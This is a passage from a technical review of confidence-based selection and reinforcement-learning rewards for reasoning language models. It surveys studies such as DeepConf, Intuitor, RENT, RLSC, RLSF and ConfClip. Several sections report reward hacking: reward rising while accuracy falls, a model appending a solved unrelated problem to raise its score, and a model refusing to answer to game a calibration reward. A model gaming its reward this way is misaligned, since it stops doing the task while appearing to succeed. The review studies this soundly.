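Counting tokens did better than the confidence score on MATH500 and about as well on GSM8K. To remove the effect of length, Mallappa measured each response's score and log-length relative to the averages for its problem, fitted a line predicting score from log-length, and ranked responses by their residuals. This ranking was no better than guessing. Shorter windows and other smoothing methods helped on MATH500, where the best reached 0.684, but none beat length on either benchmark.

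Part of the explanation is statistical. A 2,048-token response has one window, while a 10,240-token response has room for five that don't overlap. The lowest of five window scores is usually lower than a single score, even if nothing is wrong with the reasoning. For five independent draws from a normal distribution, the lowest is on average about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean.

How far the lowest window falls below the trace's mean depends on how fast confidence varies. Suppose token confidence has a standard deviation of 9. If neighboring tokens varied independently, averaging 2,048 of them would divide this by $\sqrt{2048}$, or about 45, leaving 0.2. The lowest of five windows would be about 0.2 below the mean. Real confidence also drifts slowly over hundreds or thousands of tokens, and a long window doesn't average that drift away. If the drift leaves the window averages with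 a standard deviation of 1, the lowest of five is about 1.2 below the mean.

Mallappa checked this within single responses to rule out differences between right and wrong responses. As the portion scored grew from the first 2,048 tokens to the first 6,144, the lowest-window score fell by 0.74 on MATH500 and 0.40 on GSM8K. Shuffling the tokens, which keeps their values but destroys the drift, reduced the fall to 0.15. The score for an artificial signal with the same balance of slow and fast variation, but random timing, fell by 1.10 and 0.75. Drift alone can therefore produce the fall, without any breakdown in the reasoning.

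This mechanism can't fully explain the GSM8K result, because three quarters of the answered responses there were shorter than one window, so their lowest-window score was just their average confidence. Longer GSM8K responses also had lower average confidence, with a rank correlation of −0.50 between length and average confidence among correct responses. On MATH500 that correlation was only −0.08, compared with −0.50 between length and the lowest-window score, so taking the minimum creates most of the dependence on length there.

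### Length may itself be a sign of uncertainty

Wrong responses are often much longer than right ones. *ShorterBetter* (2025) compared right and wrong responses to the same mathematics problems and found that the wrong ones were longer by an average of about 5,500 tokens for the model Mallappa used and about 5,900 tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model in the same family. A model that gets stuck tends to try more approaches and recheck more steps, so difficulty can make a response both longer and less confident.

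Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, found direct signs of this connection. They counted how often each response used the 50 tokens with the highest average entropy for the model, such as "maybe" and "perhaps". For two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, the median correlation between this count and response length was well above 0.8. For one of them, OpenThinker2-32B, the count had an AUROC of 0.738 over ten datasets, compared with 0.728 for length and 0.744 for the probability of the response. Length remained informative among questions of similar difficulty, although less so where the model was seldom right.

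If uncertainty causes some of the extra length, then controlling for length also removes some of the uncertainty that the confidence score measures. Mallappa's result is therefore compatible with a link between confidence and correctness. It still weakens the case for the lowest-window score, because a token count did at least as well, takes almost no compute, and doesn't require access to the model's probabilities.

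Length isn't a dependable substitute for confidence on every task. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports AUROCs for length between 0.757 and 0.965 on open-ended mathematics, but between 0.521 and 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. Length also transferred worst between kinds of task of the signals compared. Confidence can add more information on tasks where length varies little or is a weak sign of correctness.

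### Do DeepConf's results survive?

The audit covers one small model and fairly easy problems. Only 31 of the 200 MATH500 problems had both a right and a wrong response among the responses that gave an answer, so the 95% interval for the score with length removed is wide, from 0.372 to 0.607, and does not rule out a modest signal. GSM8K had 96 such problems and a narrower interval, 0.463 to 0.575, but most of its responses were too short for a sliding window to have any effect, as were 44% of those on MATH500.

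The voting results are even less informative about DeepConf. A majority vote solved 92.0% of the MATH500 problems, and at least one of the 16 responses was correct on 92.5%, so perfect selection could have gained at most one problem out of 200. The audit's early-stopping results are more informative because a bad rule can lose many problems. With half the full compute, drawing fewer responses solved 90.0% of the MATH500 problems, while the best confidence-based rule solved 88.4%. The methods were about equal on GSM8K.

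DeepConf's experiments used models with 8 to 120 billion parameters on problems where voting often failed, so there was far more room for improvement. The responses were also much longer. Based on the token totals, the DeepSeek model averaged about 23,000 tokens per response on the 2024 AIME, enough to fill eleven windows. In longer responses, there is more for a local score to detect, but slow drift also has more chances to lower the minimum.

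The accuracies that Fu and colleagues measured can be right even if their explanation is wrong. The explanation holds only if right responses have higher lowest-window scores than wrong responses of similar length to the same question. The method is worth using only if keeping the most confident 10% of responses beats keeping the shortest 10%, and stopping low-confidence responses early beats drawing fewer responses under the same consensus rule. Comparing DeepConf with majority voting, its main baseline, can't show whether any of these conditions is met.

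Confidence probably does add something beyond response length in larger models, because the tail score did as well as the lowest window. The tail score takes no minimum and covers at most 2,048 tokens, so the statistical effect of longer responses can't explain its results. Length could still influence it indirectly if long responses also tend to end less confidently.

The other reason comes from Braun and colleagues, who tested Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5 27B and Mistral's Magistral Small on four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge. To control for length, they sorted the responses to each benchmark into ten groups by token count and computed the AUROC within each group.

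| Score | AUROC | AUROC among responses of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Response length | 0.686 | 0.524 |
| Average token confidence, as in DeepConf | 0.678 | 0.660 |
| Average entropy | 0.673 | 0.658 |
| Average self-certainty | 0.669 | 0.625 |

Average confidence kept nearly all its value, unlike in the small model. But these AUROCs compare responses to different questions, so they may partly reflect difficulty. The researchers also tested only the average over the whole response, not the window scores. Until someone runs the same control on several responses to each hard problem, it remains unclear whether DeepConf selects better reasoning or mostly shorter responses.

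### When "Wait" is the useful step

Fu and colleagues argue that sharp drops in confidence, with repeated words such as "wait", "however" and "think again", disrupt the reasoning and lead to later errors. In Mallappa's MATH500 data, wrong responses did contain slightly more of these "reflection words", with 6.7 per thousand tokens compared with 5.8 in right ones. That is about 14 compared with 12 in a window of 2,048 tokens.

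On MATH500, confidence fell at reflection words to an average of 1.3 standard deviations below the response's mean, then recovered over about 50 tokens. The dip had the same shape in right and wrong responses, so it doesn't show whether the model is about to fix a mistake. A response with more reflection words has a lower smoothed score whether the model's checks succeed or fail.

Whether a model revises its reasoning seems to matter more than whether it hesitates. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to label behaviors in reasoning traces, including expressing doubt and revising an earlier step. In one experiment, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered 250 MATH500 problems eight times each. Among traces for the same problem, those with a self-correction were right 27 percentage points more often than those without one. The difference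 for expressions of doubt was only 0.6 points. GPT-4o could see the correct answer while labeling, which may have made it more likely to count a change as a correction when the change led to the right answer, so the 27-point difference is probably too high.

Checking can also do harm. Guan and colleagues describe a model that found the right answer to a geometry problem, made a small calculation error while verifying it, and then repeatedly wrote "Wait" without recovering. Their method ends the reasoning when recent entropy rises well above the average for the trace so far. This rule would help here, but it could also cut off a correction in progress, such as the one in the shirt example, where the uncertain tokens lead to 50.

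*SELFDOUBT* addresses the ambiguity by comparing how much doubt a trace expresses with how much explicit self-checking it contains. Token confidence doesn't distinguish between the two, so a filter based on it removes some responses because they contain self-checking. Length limits cause a similar problem. When Mallappa simulated stopping every response at a fixed number of tokens, accuracy was far worse than with a smaller number of complete responses, because the limit removed long responses that would have added votes for the right answer.

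## What does training on trace confidence do?

Training on trace confidence changes the model, whereas selecting by it only chooses among responses the model already writes. Training can therefore increase how often the model writes any kind of text that scores well without being right. In most experiments, accuracy rises within a few dozen updates, sometimes by as much as it does in training with reference answers. If training continues, accuracy often falls while the reward keeps rising.

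### Rewards that cover the whole response

Four methods account for most of this work. In the notation used earlier, their rewards for a response of $T$ tokens are:

| Method | Reward |
|---|---|
| Intuitor | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t SC_t$ |
| RENT, EM-RL (token version) | $-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H_t$ |
| EM-RL (trajectory version) | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ |
| RLSC | $\prod_t p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ |

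Intuitor is the self-certainty method of Zhao and colleagues, and RENT is the entropy method of Prabhudesai and colleagues. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the 2025 paper behind EM-RL starts from the idea that instruction-tuned models can already reason better than their usual output suggests. He and colleagues write EM-RL's entropy reward as an average over tokens, while Zhao and colleagues describe it as a sum, which penalizes every extra token.

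RLSC comes from Li, Skripkin and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Is All You Need*. Its instructions mention keeping "only the answer tokens", but by this they mean the whole response without the question. The objective is the probability that two independent responses would be identical:

$$\sum_{y} p(y \mid x)^2$$

The paper derives this formula from majority voting, but the formula compares complete responses rather than answers. In the earlier example with six wordings for 22 and one for 24, a majority vote usually picks 22, whereas training on this objective makes 24 more likely.

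RLSC may depend very little on confidence. Its training code weights each response by its probability plus a small constant, such as 0.1. A 500-token response with a typical token probability of 0.95 has a total probability of about $10^{-11}$, so nearly all the weight comes from the constant, and every response gets about the same weight. Training is then close to fine-tuning the model on its own samples. The researchers left a full test of the constant to future work, so their results are weak evidence about confidence as a reward.

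With the other rewards, fluency can determine the direction of an update. In the shirt example, the wrong response had a higher average log-probability than the one that corrected itself. If these were the only two responses in a group, the wrong one would get an advantage of 1 and the right one −1, so training would reinforce even the mistaken "40".

### Early gains

In the version published at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, Zhao and colleagues report that Intuitor does as well on mathematics as training with reference answers and generalizes better to code. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a base model with no instruction tuning, for one pass through 7,500 MATH problems. The table gives the model's accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks, on writing programs (LiveCodeBench) and on reasoning about code (CRUXEval).

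| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Matches the reference answer | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Matches the most common answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

"Matches" slightly overstates the mathematics results at this size, where training with self-certainty scores two to three points lower than training with reference answers. The gap closed in larger models. Qwen2.5-7B reached 75.0% on MATH500 with either reward, and the 14-billion-parameter version reached 77.0% with self-certainty and 75.8% with reference answers.

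The code results are more surprising, because the training data contained only mathematics. Trace confidence is practical for code because a majority vote between programs is hard to define. But the gain on LiveCodeBench depended on the KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting away from its starting point. Without the penalty, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 8.1%, below its score before training. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 19.0% when trained on self-certainty and 20.0% when trained on reference answers. The advantage on CRUXEval was more consistent, at about four points for both larger models.

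Most of the improvement came early. After ten updates, the 3-billion-parameter model had reached 81.1% on GSM8K and 61.8% on MATH500, compared with 75.8% and 59.6% for training with reference answers. Training continued for nearly fifty more updates, and both scores ended slightly lower. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) also reports meaningful gains within ten steps and warns that lowering entropy beyond a certain point may harm reasoning.

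RENT also improved instruction-tuned models. It raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76.2% to 82.3% on MATH500 and from 11.0% to 27.0% on the 2024 AIME. RLSC trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialized in mathematics for only 10 or 20 steps on the 30 problems of the same AIME, and the model's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 51.4% to 72.6%. A gain of 21 points from 30 unlabeled problems is too large and too quick to come from learning new mathematics.

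### How much of the gain is format?

A model can lose points by leaving out the box around its final answer, rambling after the answer or starting another problem. Training that makes its output more regular can fix these faults without improving its reasoning. Li, Skripkin and colleagues write that the untrained model "often fails to function properly" in their evaluation. Some of Intuitor's baselines have the same problem. The untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.2% on GSM8K, and the untrained 7-billion-parameter model scored 55.3%, well below the 3-billion-parameter model's 67.3%.

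Prabhudesai and colleagues checked for this by training the same models with a reward for correct formatting alone. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the results were:

| Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.6% | 76.2% | 42.3% | 11.0% | 31.1% |
| Format reward | 91.3% | 77.4% | 45.8% | 15.6% | 33.8% |
| Random reward | 91.0% | 77.4% | 45.9% | 15.6% | 34.2% |
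| RENT | 91.1% | 82.3% | 51.8% | 27.0% | 36.5% |

Format explains about a fifth of RENT's gain on MATH500 and under a third on AIME. Rewarding responses at random gave almost the same scores as rewarding format, so some of the improvement seems to come from training of any kind. RENT still scores several points higher than either, which is the best evidence here that low entropy carries information about correctness.

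RENT trained and tested on the same questions on every benchmark except GSM8K. This was deliberate, because the goal was to adapt a model to a set of questions without seeing the answers. That is a legitimate use, but it doesn't show that the model became better at reasoning in general. Across six models, RENT beat the format reward in 22 of 24 comparisons on the four benchmarks that reused the training questions, and in three of six on GSM8K. On GSM8K, Mistral-7B-Instruct scored ten points higher with RENT than with the format reward, while the other five differences were all within one point. Four of those five models already scored above 85% before training, which left little room for improvement, but GSM8K is the only test with unseen questions.

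The comparison with other label-free rewards also depends on AIME. RENT averaged 57.7% over the five benchmarks, compared with 55.9% for rewarding the majority answer and 55.5% for Intuitor. Without AIME, RENT and the majority reward are practically tied at about 65%. RENT's lead on AIME is about three problems out of 30.

### The reward keeps rising and accuracy falls

He and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems with five label-free rewards, tuning the settings separately for each, and tested it on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. Four of the rewards were the trace-wide ones in the table above, and the fifth was majority voting. Accuracy rose and then fell with all of them, but in different ways:

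| Reward | How training failed |
|---|---|
| Self-certainty | Slow decline, without collapse in one pass through the data |
| Majority answer | Slow decline, without collapse in one pass through the data |
| Average negative entropy | Repetitive text |
| Average log-probability | Repetitive text |
| Probability of the response | Very short responses |

Responses get shorter because the reward is a product of probabilities that is then normalized within each group. If the most likely response in a group of eight has a log-probability of −40 and the next has −50, the first is about 22,000 times as probable. After normalization, it has an advantage of about 2.6, and the other seven have about −0.4 each. Training therefore reinforces a single response in each group, usually a short one.

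He et al. expect that averaging over length would reduce this problem. But in their own results, the average log-probability reward, which already does this, led to repetition, which suggests that averaging replaces one problem with another. Zhao et al. saw much the same when the summed log-probability made Qwen2.5-3B's responses shrink to almost nothing, while the average made Qwen2.5-1.5B write longer and longer ones. With an entropy reward, the 1.5B model ended up printing the same character whatever the question.

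Self-certainty may decline more slowly because it is less directly tied to repeating likely tokens. A token can be the most likely choice at a position without making self-certainty high. Self-certainty was also the only reward for which He and colleagues found that a KL penalty could prevent collapse, which is another reason to prefer it.

Still, "all methods" in their conclusions doesn't include answer confidence. They list RLSF, which scores only the answer's tokens, but didn't train a model with it. The experiment also doesn't establish that every run must collapse. Most of its comparisons use one small model, and the longest run, about 1,000 steps, used the majority reward.

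*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a toy model to show how the same reward can help at first and harm later. Most of the toy model's responses to a question are wrong with low self-certainty, some are correct with medium self-certainty, and a very few are wrong with high self-certainty. If the three self-certainty scores are spaced 1 apart, training multiplies the starting probabilities of these three kinds of response by $1$, $e^{\theta}$ and $e^{2\theta}$, where $\theta$ grows with each update, and rescales them to sum to 1.

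| Amount of training | Wrong, low score | Correct, medium score | Wrong, high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta = 0$ | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| $\theta = 2.19$ | 24% | 52% | 24% |
| $\theta = 5$ | 0.3% | 11% | 88% |

At the start, higher self-certainty usually means a response is correct, because correct responses outnumber confident mistakes by 19 to 1. Training removes the unsure mistakes, and accuracy climbs to 52%. Only correct responses and confident mistakes then remain, and the mistakes get the higher reward. The example proves only that this can happen. But it suggests that a score that ranks responses well before training may not be a good reward throughout, because training changes the mix of responses to be ranked.

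### Mostly sharpening

He and colleagues also trained the model on one problem at a time, using 25 problems from MATH500 and average log-probability as the reward. After 100 passes, its most likely answer had changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer that was already most likely.

The result comes from only 25 problems, so it could depend on which ones were chosen. But it fits the quick early gains, because a model that often reaches the right answer under random sampling can score higher just by answering more consistently.

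Training a model to be more confident on one problem can also change its answers to others. The researchers picked six problems on which the most confident response was usually wrong and trained on each separately. The model's answers then went from wrong to right on two problems it hadn't trained on. These were the same two that had become right when the model trained on them alone, so their answers were probably easy to change. But reinforcing mistakes can't have taught the model the right method, so the more likely cause is a general change, such as less random wording or a more regular layout.

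Whether training collapses also depends on the size of the training set. With the majority reward and 600 updates, training on 32 or 128 problems didn't collapse, while training on 512 or more did. Training on 32 problems improved accuracy on AIME and AMC even when the problems were selected because the majority answer was wrong. If trace confidence behaves the same way, the success of RENT and RLSC on very small problem sets is consistent with the collapses on larger ones, but is weak evidence of how far the reward would scale.

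### Confident, fluent and wrong

Lu and colleagues recorded an especially sharp collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with Intuitor on MATH and compared two points in the same run:

| Training step | Self-certainty | Token entropy | MATH accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 55.0 | 0.096 | 73.4% |
| 80 | 61.5 | 0.028 | 0% |

They also saw accuracy fall to zero with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Noise in the size of the reward doesn't seem to be the cause. When they gave a reward of 1 to the two most self-certain responses in each group of eight and 0 to the rest, accuracy peaked at 75.9% and ended at 6.1%. Randomly dropping 40% of the responses slowed the decline but still left accuracy at 15.1%. The ranking itself was leading the model in the wrong direction. (Their own method, which compares selected parts of the confidence scores, held up much better.)

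One response from the end of training resembles the fluent mistakes described earlier. The problem asks for the sum of the proper divisors of 284, which is 220, and then for the sum of the proper divisors of that result, which is 284. The model computed that 284 divided by 2 is 142 but left 142 out of its list of divisors. It checked the list several times, with lines such as "71 × 4 = 284", without finding the omission, and continued with a first sum of 78. The response had a self-certainty of 101.6, compared with 93.7 for the correct response from earlier in training. Both numbers are higher than those in the table, probably because the researchers generated these examples at a lower temperature, which makes every distribution more peaked.

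The 0% accuracy suggests that the model stopped giving usable answers, rather than reasoning fluently to a wrong answer every time. A model that still gave answers would get at least a few of nearly 5,000 problems right, if only by luck. One possible reason is length. Training cut responses off at 3,072 tokens, and the mistaken response about 284 ran to 3,641 only because the researchers raised the limit for that comparison. If validation used the training limit, many responses may have been cut off before they reached an answer. The severity varies a lot between experiments. In another comparison in the same paper, Intuitor's accuracy fell only from 69.7% to 62.7%.

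Zhao and colleagues found a related problem with length in an experiment where they scored responses with a frozen copy of the original model instead of the model in training. After about 100 updates, the model had learned to append a second, already solved problem to its response. Such padding can raise an average confidence score. Accuracy collapsed, perhaps partly because a program that looks for the last boxed answer would pick up the answer to the wrong problem.

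They conclude that scoring with the current model prevents this kind of exploitation, and their 3-billion-parameter model did stay stable. But their first attempt with the 7-billion-parameter model failed even though they scored with the current model. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model already tended to solve the given problem and then start on an unrelated one, and training made this worse. They had to simplify the prompt, lower the learning rate and sample 16 responses per problem before the run became stable.

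The collapse runs are strong evidence that trace confidence can rise while accuracy falls, but much weaker evidence about why. Confidence, length, formatting and repetition all changed at once, and any of them could lower accuracy. The cause of the early gains is also unclear, since they may come from better layout as well as better reasoning. None of these experiments isolated fluent but wrong reasoning. That would require looking only at finished responses of similar length with a valid answer, and checking whether training raised the share that are confident and wrong.

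### Combining trace confidence with correctness

A reference answer can stop the reward from favoring confident mistakes, but the results depend on how one combines it with trace confidence. When Zhao and colleagues averaged the advantages from self-certainty and from reference answers, the 3-billion-parameter model reached 63.2% on MATH500, about the same as the 63.6% from reference answers alone. Training for one pass with self-certainty and then one with reference answers worked better, reaching 67.2%, compared with 64.4% for two passes with reference answers. The difference is 14 problems out of 500, so the result needs repeating, but it fits the idea that trace confidence is most useful early in training.

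Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ConfClip*, multiply the two signals instead. Their starting point is that a lucky guess deserves less reward than a confident correct answer, and a confident mistake deserves the largest penalty. They considered using the probability of the final answer as the measure of confidence but rejected it because the trace has often settled the answer by then (implicit answer conditioning). They use the typical token probability of the whole response instead:

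$$s = \Big(\prod_{t} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big)^{1/T}$$

A correct response earns $s$ and a wrong one earns $-s$. For Qwen2.5-3B, ConfClip reached 64.3% on MATH, compared with 63.1% for ordinary correctness rewards, and its average on the 2024 AIME rose from 1.8% to 5.2%. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 0.9 points on MATH and 3.0 on GSM8K, but its AIME score barely changed. Late in training, its responses were shorter than those from ordinary training.

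ConfClip is named for a limit on the reward, which the method turned out to need. Suppose all four responses to a hard question are wrong, with $s$ equal to 0.75, 0.65, 0.65 and 0.55. Their rewards are −0.75, −0.65, −0.65 and −0.55, and after normalization the least confident response has an advantage of 1.4. The model can improve its reward by writing wrong answers with less and less confidence. In a run without a limit, the model did this and soon produced only wrong answers. ConfClip keeps the rewards for wrong responses between −1 and −0.8. All four responses then earn −0.8, so the question has no effect on the model.

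The limit is also the only part of the design that Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested separately. They didn't compare whole-response weighting with answer-only weighting, so their argument against answer confidence is plausible but untested. Their gains may not depend on the model telling sound from unsound reasoning. With ordinary correctness rewards, a question has no effect on training if every sampled response is right. ConfClip still reinforces the most confident response to such a question, which amounts to training on trace confidence with the mistakes filtered out. That could explain the shorter responses, and some of the improvement may come from more questions affecting the model.

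## What does training on answer confidence do?

No one seems to have published an experiment that trains a model only on its own answer confidence and recomputes the score as the model changes. The nearest method, RLSF, uses answer confidence once, to rank the original model's responses, and then trains on the ranking. It raised accuracy in five of six tests, by at most seven percentage points. If answer confidence were the only reward, a model could earn it by settling on any answer early and repeating it at the end. This failure is a prediction, but experiments with other rewards make it plausible.

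### A score that detects reasoning

RLSF takes its score from Wang and Zhou, who wanted to get models to reason without prompting them to. They gave a model a bare question, took the ten most likely first tokens, and let the model continue from each by always choosing the most likely next token. They then scored each response by the gap between the two most likely tokens at each position of the answer $a$:

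$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{t \in a}\Big(p_t^{(1)} - p_t^{(2)}\Big)$$

Using only the top token's probability worked slightly worse. The table gives PaLM 2's accuracy on 100 GSM8K problems and on questions about whether a celebrity was born in an even or odd year.

| Response chosen | GSM8K | Birth year |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely token at every step | 44% | 57% |
| Highest total log-probability of ten | 37% | 55% |
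| Highest average log-probability of ten | 51% | 57% |
| Largest answer gap of ten | 72% | 95% |

The gap works so well here because many of the ten responses contain no reasoning. It was 0.117 when PaLM 2 answered immediately that Nicolas Cage was born in an odd year, and 0.978 when it first gave the year, 1964, and then answered that it was even. On the GSM8K problems, 88% of the responses with the largest gap contained reasoning steps.

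These results are good evidence that the gap can be used to distinguish answers the model worked out from guesses, but much weaker evidence that it can be used to distinguish sound reasoning from unsound reasoning. A reward needs to make the second distinction once every response contains a trace.

### From a ranking to a trained model

Choosing among ten responses makes every question about ten times as expensive to answer. van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, try to train the benefit into the model so that one response is enough. Their method, RLSF, works as follows:

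1. A frozen copy of the model writes ten responses to each training question, in the same way as above.
2. To find the answer, a program appends "So the answer is", lets the model finish the sentence, and searches the response for the same string.
3. The program computes the gap over that string and ranks the ten responses by it.
4. Pairs from the ranking train a reward model, which is a copy of the language model that outputs one number for a whole response.
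5. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trains the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly, with a KL penalty.

For a pair in which $y^+$ has the larger gap and $y^-$ the smaller, the reward model $R$ minimizes:

$$-\log \sigma\big(R(y^+) - R(y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

By the fifth step, the calculation no longer uses the gap itself. He et al. list the gap as RLSF's reward, but the reward in the reinforcement learning stage is the reward model's output. The reward model reads the whole response, so it can learn to favor anything that tended to accompany a large gap, such as worked steps or a concise style. RLSF therefore tests answer confidence as a reward only indirectly.

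A second version skips the reward model and trains on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other.

### What RLSF improved

The table compares a single response from the original model, the response with the largest gap among ten from the original model, and a single response from the PPO version of RLSF. The Qwen model has 7 billion parameters and was trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and Phi-2 is a small Microsoft model. MultiArith contains arithmetic word problems, and ARC Easy contains elementary science questions.

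| Model and test | Accuracy: one, best of ten, RLSF | Calibration error: one, best of ten, RLSF |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MultiArith | 79.4%, 77.8%, 78.1% | 0.208, 0.222, 0.184 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 53.7%, 58.5%, 58.6% | 0.429, 0.415, 0.419 |
| Gemma 2, MultiArith | 98.1%, 99.0%, 98.8% | 0.074, 0.041, 0.078 |
| Gemma 2, GSM8K | 85.6%, 89.2%, 88.1% | 0.122, 0.109, 0.125 |
| Gemma 2, ARC Easy | 97.0%, 96.3%, 97.0% | 0.161, 0.030, 0.051 |
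| Phi-2, CommonsenseQA | 54.5%, 58.9%, 61.1% | 0.251, 0.231, 0.196 |

RLSF achieved its aim of making a single response about as accurate as one chosen from ten. But when the researchers used the same rankings with DPO, accuracy fell on all four arithmetic tests, so the benefit depends on more than the confidence score. RLSF also outperformed PPO with URM, a strong public reward model, but that was an easy baseline to beat because training with URM left both models less accurate on arithmetic than no training.

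The experiments include no trace-confidence reward and no random ranking, so we can't tell whether scoring the answer caused the improvement. Some of the improvement may come from format. The prompts contained only the question, and 53.7% on GSM8K is far below the 90.6% that Prabhudesai and colleagues measured for the ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B before training it.

van Niekerk and colleagues present better calibration as one of RLSF's main benefits, but the largest improvement in the table may have a simple cause. On ARC Easy, Gemma 2 was wrong on only 3% of the questions, so overconfidence can explain at most 0.03 of its original calibration error of 0.161. The rest was underconfidence. Training that makes a model more confident across the board would reduce this error without teaching the model anything about when it is wrong.

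For Qwen on GSM8K, calibration error fell slightly, from 0.429 to 0.419, while accuracy rose by five points to 58.6%. A model with that accuracy that was always fully confident would have an error of 0.414, so the trained model is no better calibrated than constant certainty. The original model was a little better calibrated than constant certainty at its own accuracy (0.429 against 0.463). On MultiArith the change went the other way. Without AUROCs, we can't tell whether RLSF improved the ranking of right answers over wrong ones.

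In one of the published examples, the model was less confident in a mistake after training. When asked what a person gains by thinking hard about a new subject, it chose "fatigue" instead of "knowledge" both before and after training, but its probability for "fatigue" fell from 0.993 to 0.712. In both responses the model gave its answer before explaining it, so it could not have copied the answer from a preceding reasoning trace.

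### Why early commitment could pay

When the reward is answer confidence, computed by the model being trained, it is highest if every trace leaves only one possible answer, whether or not it is correct. This follows from the entropy identity shown earlier. Careful reasoning can produce such a trace, but so can stating a number in the first line and never contradicting it.

Take a model whose careful traces are right 70% of the time and end with an answer confidence of 0.95, because some doubt usually remains. When it asserts an answer first, it is right 30% of the time but ends with a confidence of 0.999. If a fraction $q$ of its responses assert the answer first, then:

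$$\text{accuracy} = 0.70 - 0.40\,q, \qquad \text{average reward} = 0.95 + 0.049\,q$$

Training on the reward raises $q$ and lowers accuracy. The small size of the difference in confidence does little to limit this effect, because group-relative training magnifies the difference. In a group with three careful responses and one early assertion, the assertion gets an advantage of 1.73 and each careful response gets −0.58.

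A model couldn't exploit the score by answering at once, because it would have nothing to copy. The immediate answer of 60 to the problem about glasses had a gap of only 0.058. The model has to write the answer twice, so that the scored mention is a copy of an unscored one. Scoring the last box is easy to exploit in this way, while scoring the first mention would penalize an early guess. RLSF's method section doesn't specify which mention counts.

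A less extreme form would be harder to notice. The model could keep writing long traces but stop making the checks that sometimes turn up a second candidate answer. The traces would still look like reasoning, and answer confidence would rise because they left no second candidate unresolved.

### The missing experiment

No run with an answer-only reward directly confirms this. The correlations that Prabhudesai and colleagues measured before training can't show what a model would learn from such a reward.

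Jin and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on the two-token gap, but averaged it over the whole response. With this and three other trace-wide rewards, responses to programming problems shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 within 100 steps. Training with real test cases kept them at about 5,300. This apparent early commitment may not carry over to an answer-only reward, because only a trace-wide average directly rewards leaving out uncertain tokens.

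The sample outputs from RLSF include one answer with no reasoning and one that the model justified only after giving it. The reward model gave the answer without reasoning a positive but not especially high score. Van Niekerk and colleagues don't report how common such responses were before and after training, so these examples can't show whether training caused them. The researchers acknowledge that RLSF doesn't guarantee any reasoning.

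A similar failure has occurred with confidence that a model states in words. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) trained a model first for correct answers and then only on a reward for the accuracy of its stated confidence. The reward kept rising while responses became much shorter. In one, the model stated a confidence of 0.003 and then asked for more context instead of answering. This made its low confidence accurate, because a response without an answer was sure to be wrong. An answer-probability reward would push confidence up instead of down, but the example shows how quickly a model can stop doing the task when the reward doesn't depend on a correct answer.

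### An answer copied from another question

The best evidence for the mechanism comes from *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, by Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues at Amazon. They used Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The models reasoned and then wrote a single decision token, such as an option letter or "Safe". The probability of that token is the simplest form of answer confidence.

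The researchers sampled 64 responses per question from the untrained models. In 94.6% to 99.9% of the responses on CommonsenseQA and a content moderation dataset, the model gave its decision a probability above 0.99. The researchers then replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning that had led to a different decision on another question. The model switched to that decision in 92% to 100% of cases, usually still with a probability very close to 1.

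Implicit answer conditioning can work even when the trace isn't about the question. An answer-only reward would give such a trace nearly the maximum score. But careful traces already score almost as high in these models, so committing to an answer early would add little to the reward. Training might then amplify small, arbitrary differences in confidence instead of moving steadily toward early answers.

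### Can a correctness reward restore doubt?

The same study also trained the models by ordinary reinforcement learning with reference answers, and by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the correct label without a reasoning trace. The figures below are averages over the three models. Accuracy and calibration error cover four datasets, and AUROC covers the two on content moderation.

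| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.1% | 0.182 | 0.694 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 83.2% | 0.063 | 0.761 |
| Correctness reward | 86.0% | 0.133 | 0.667 |
| Correctness reward with decision-token targets | 86.3% | 0.085 | 0.771 |

The correctness reward reduced calibration error only because the models were right more often, while their confidence stayed close to 1. Yaldiz and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning can't fix this, since it can only strengthen responses the model already writes, and almost none of those have moderate confidence. Their argument is convincing for these models, but a 0-or-1 reward wouldn't favor moderate confidence even if such responses were common. The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is also not quite fair, because the fine-tuned models answered without a trace and had no conclusion to copy.

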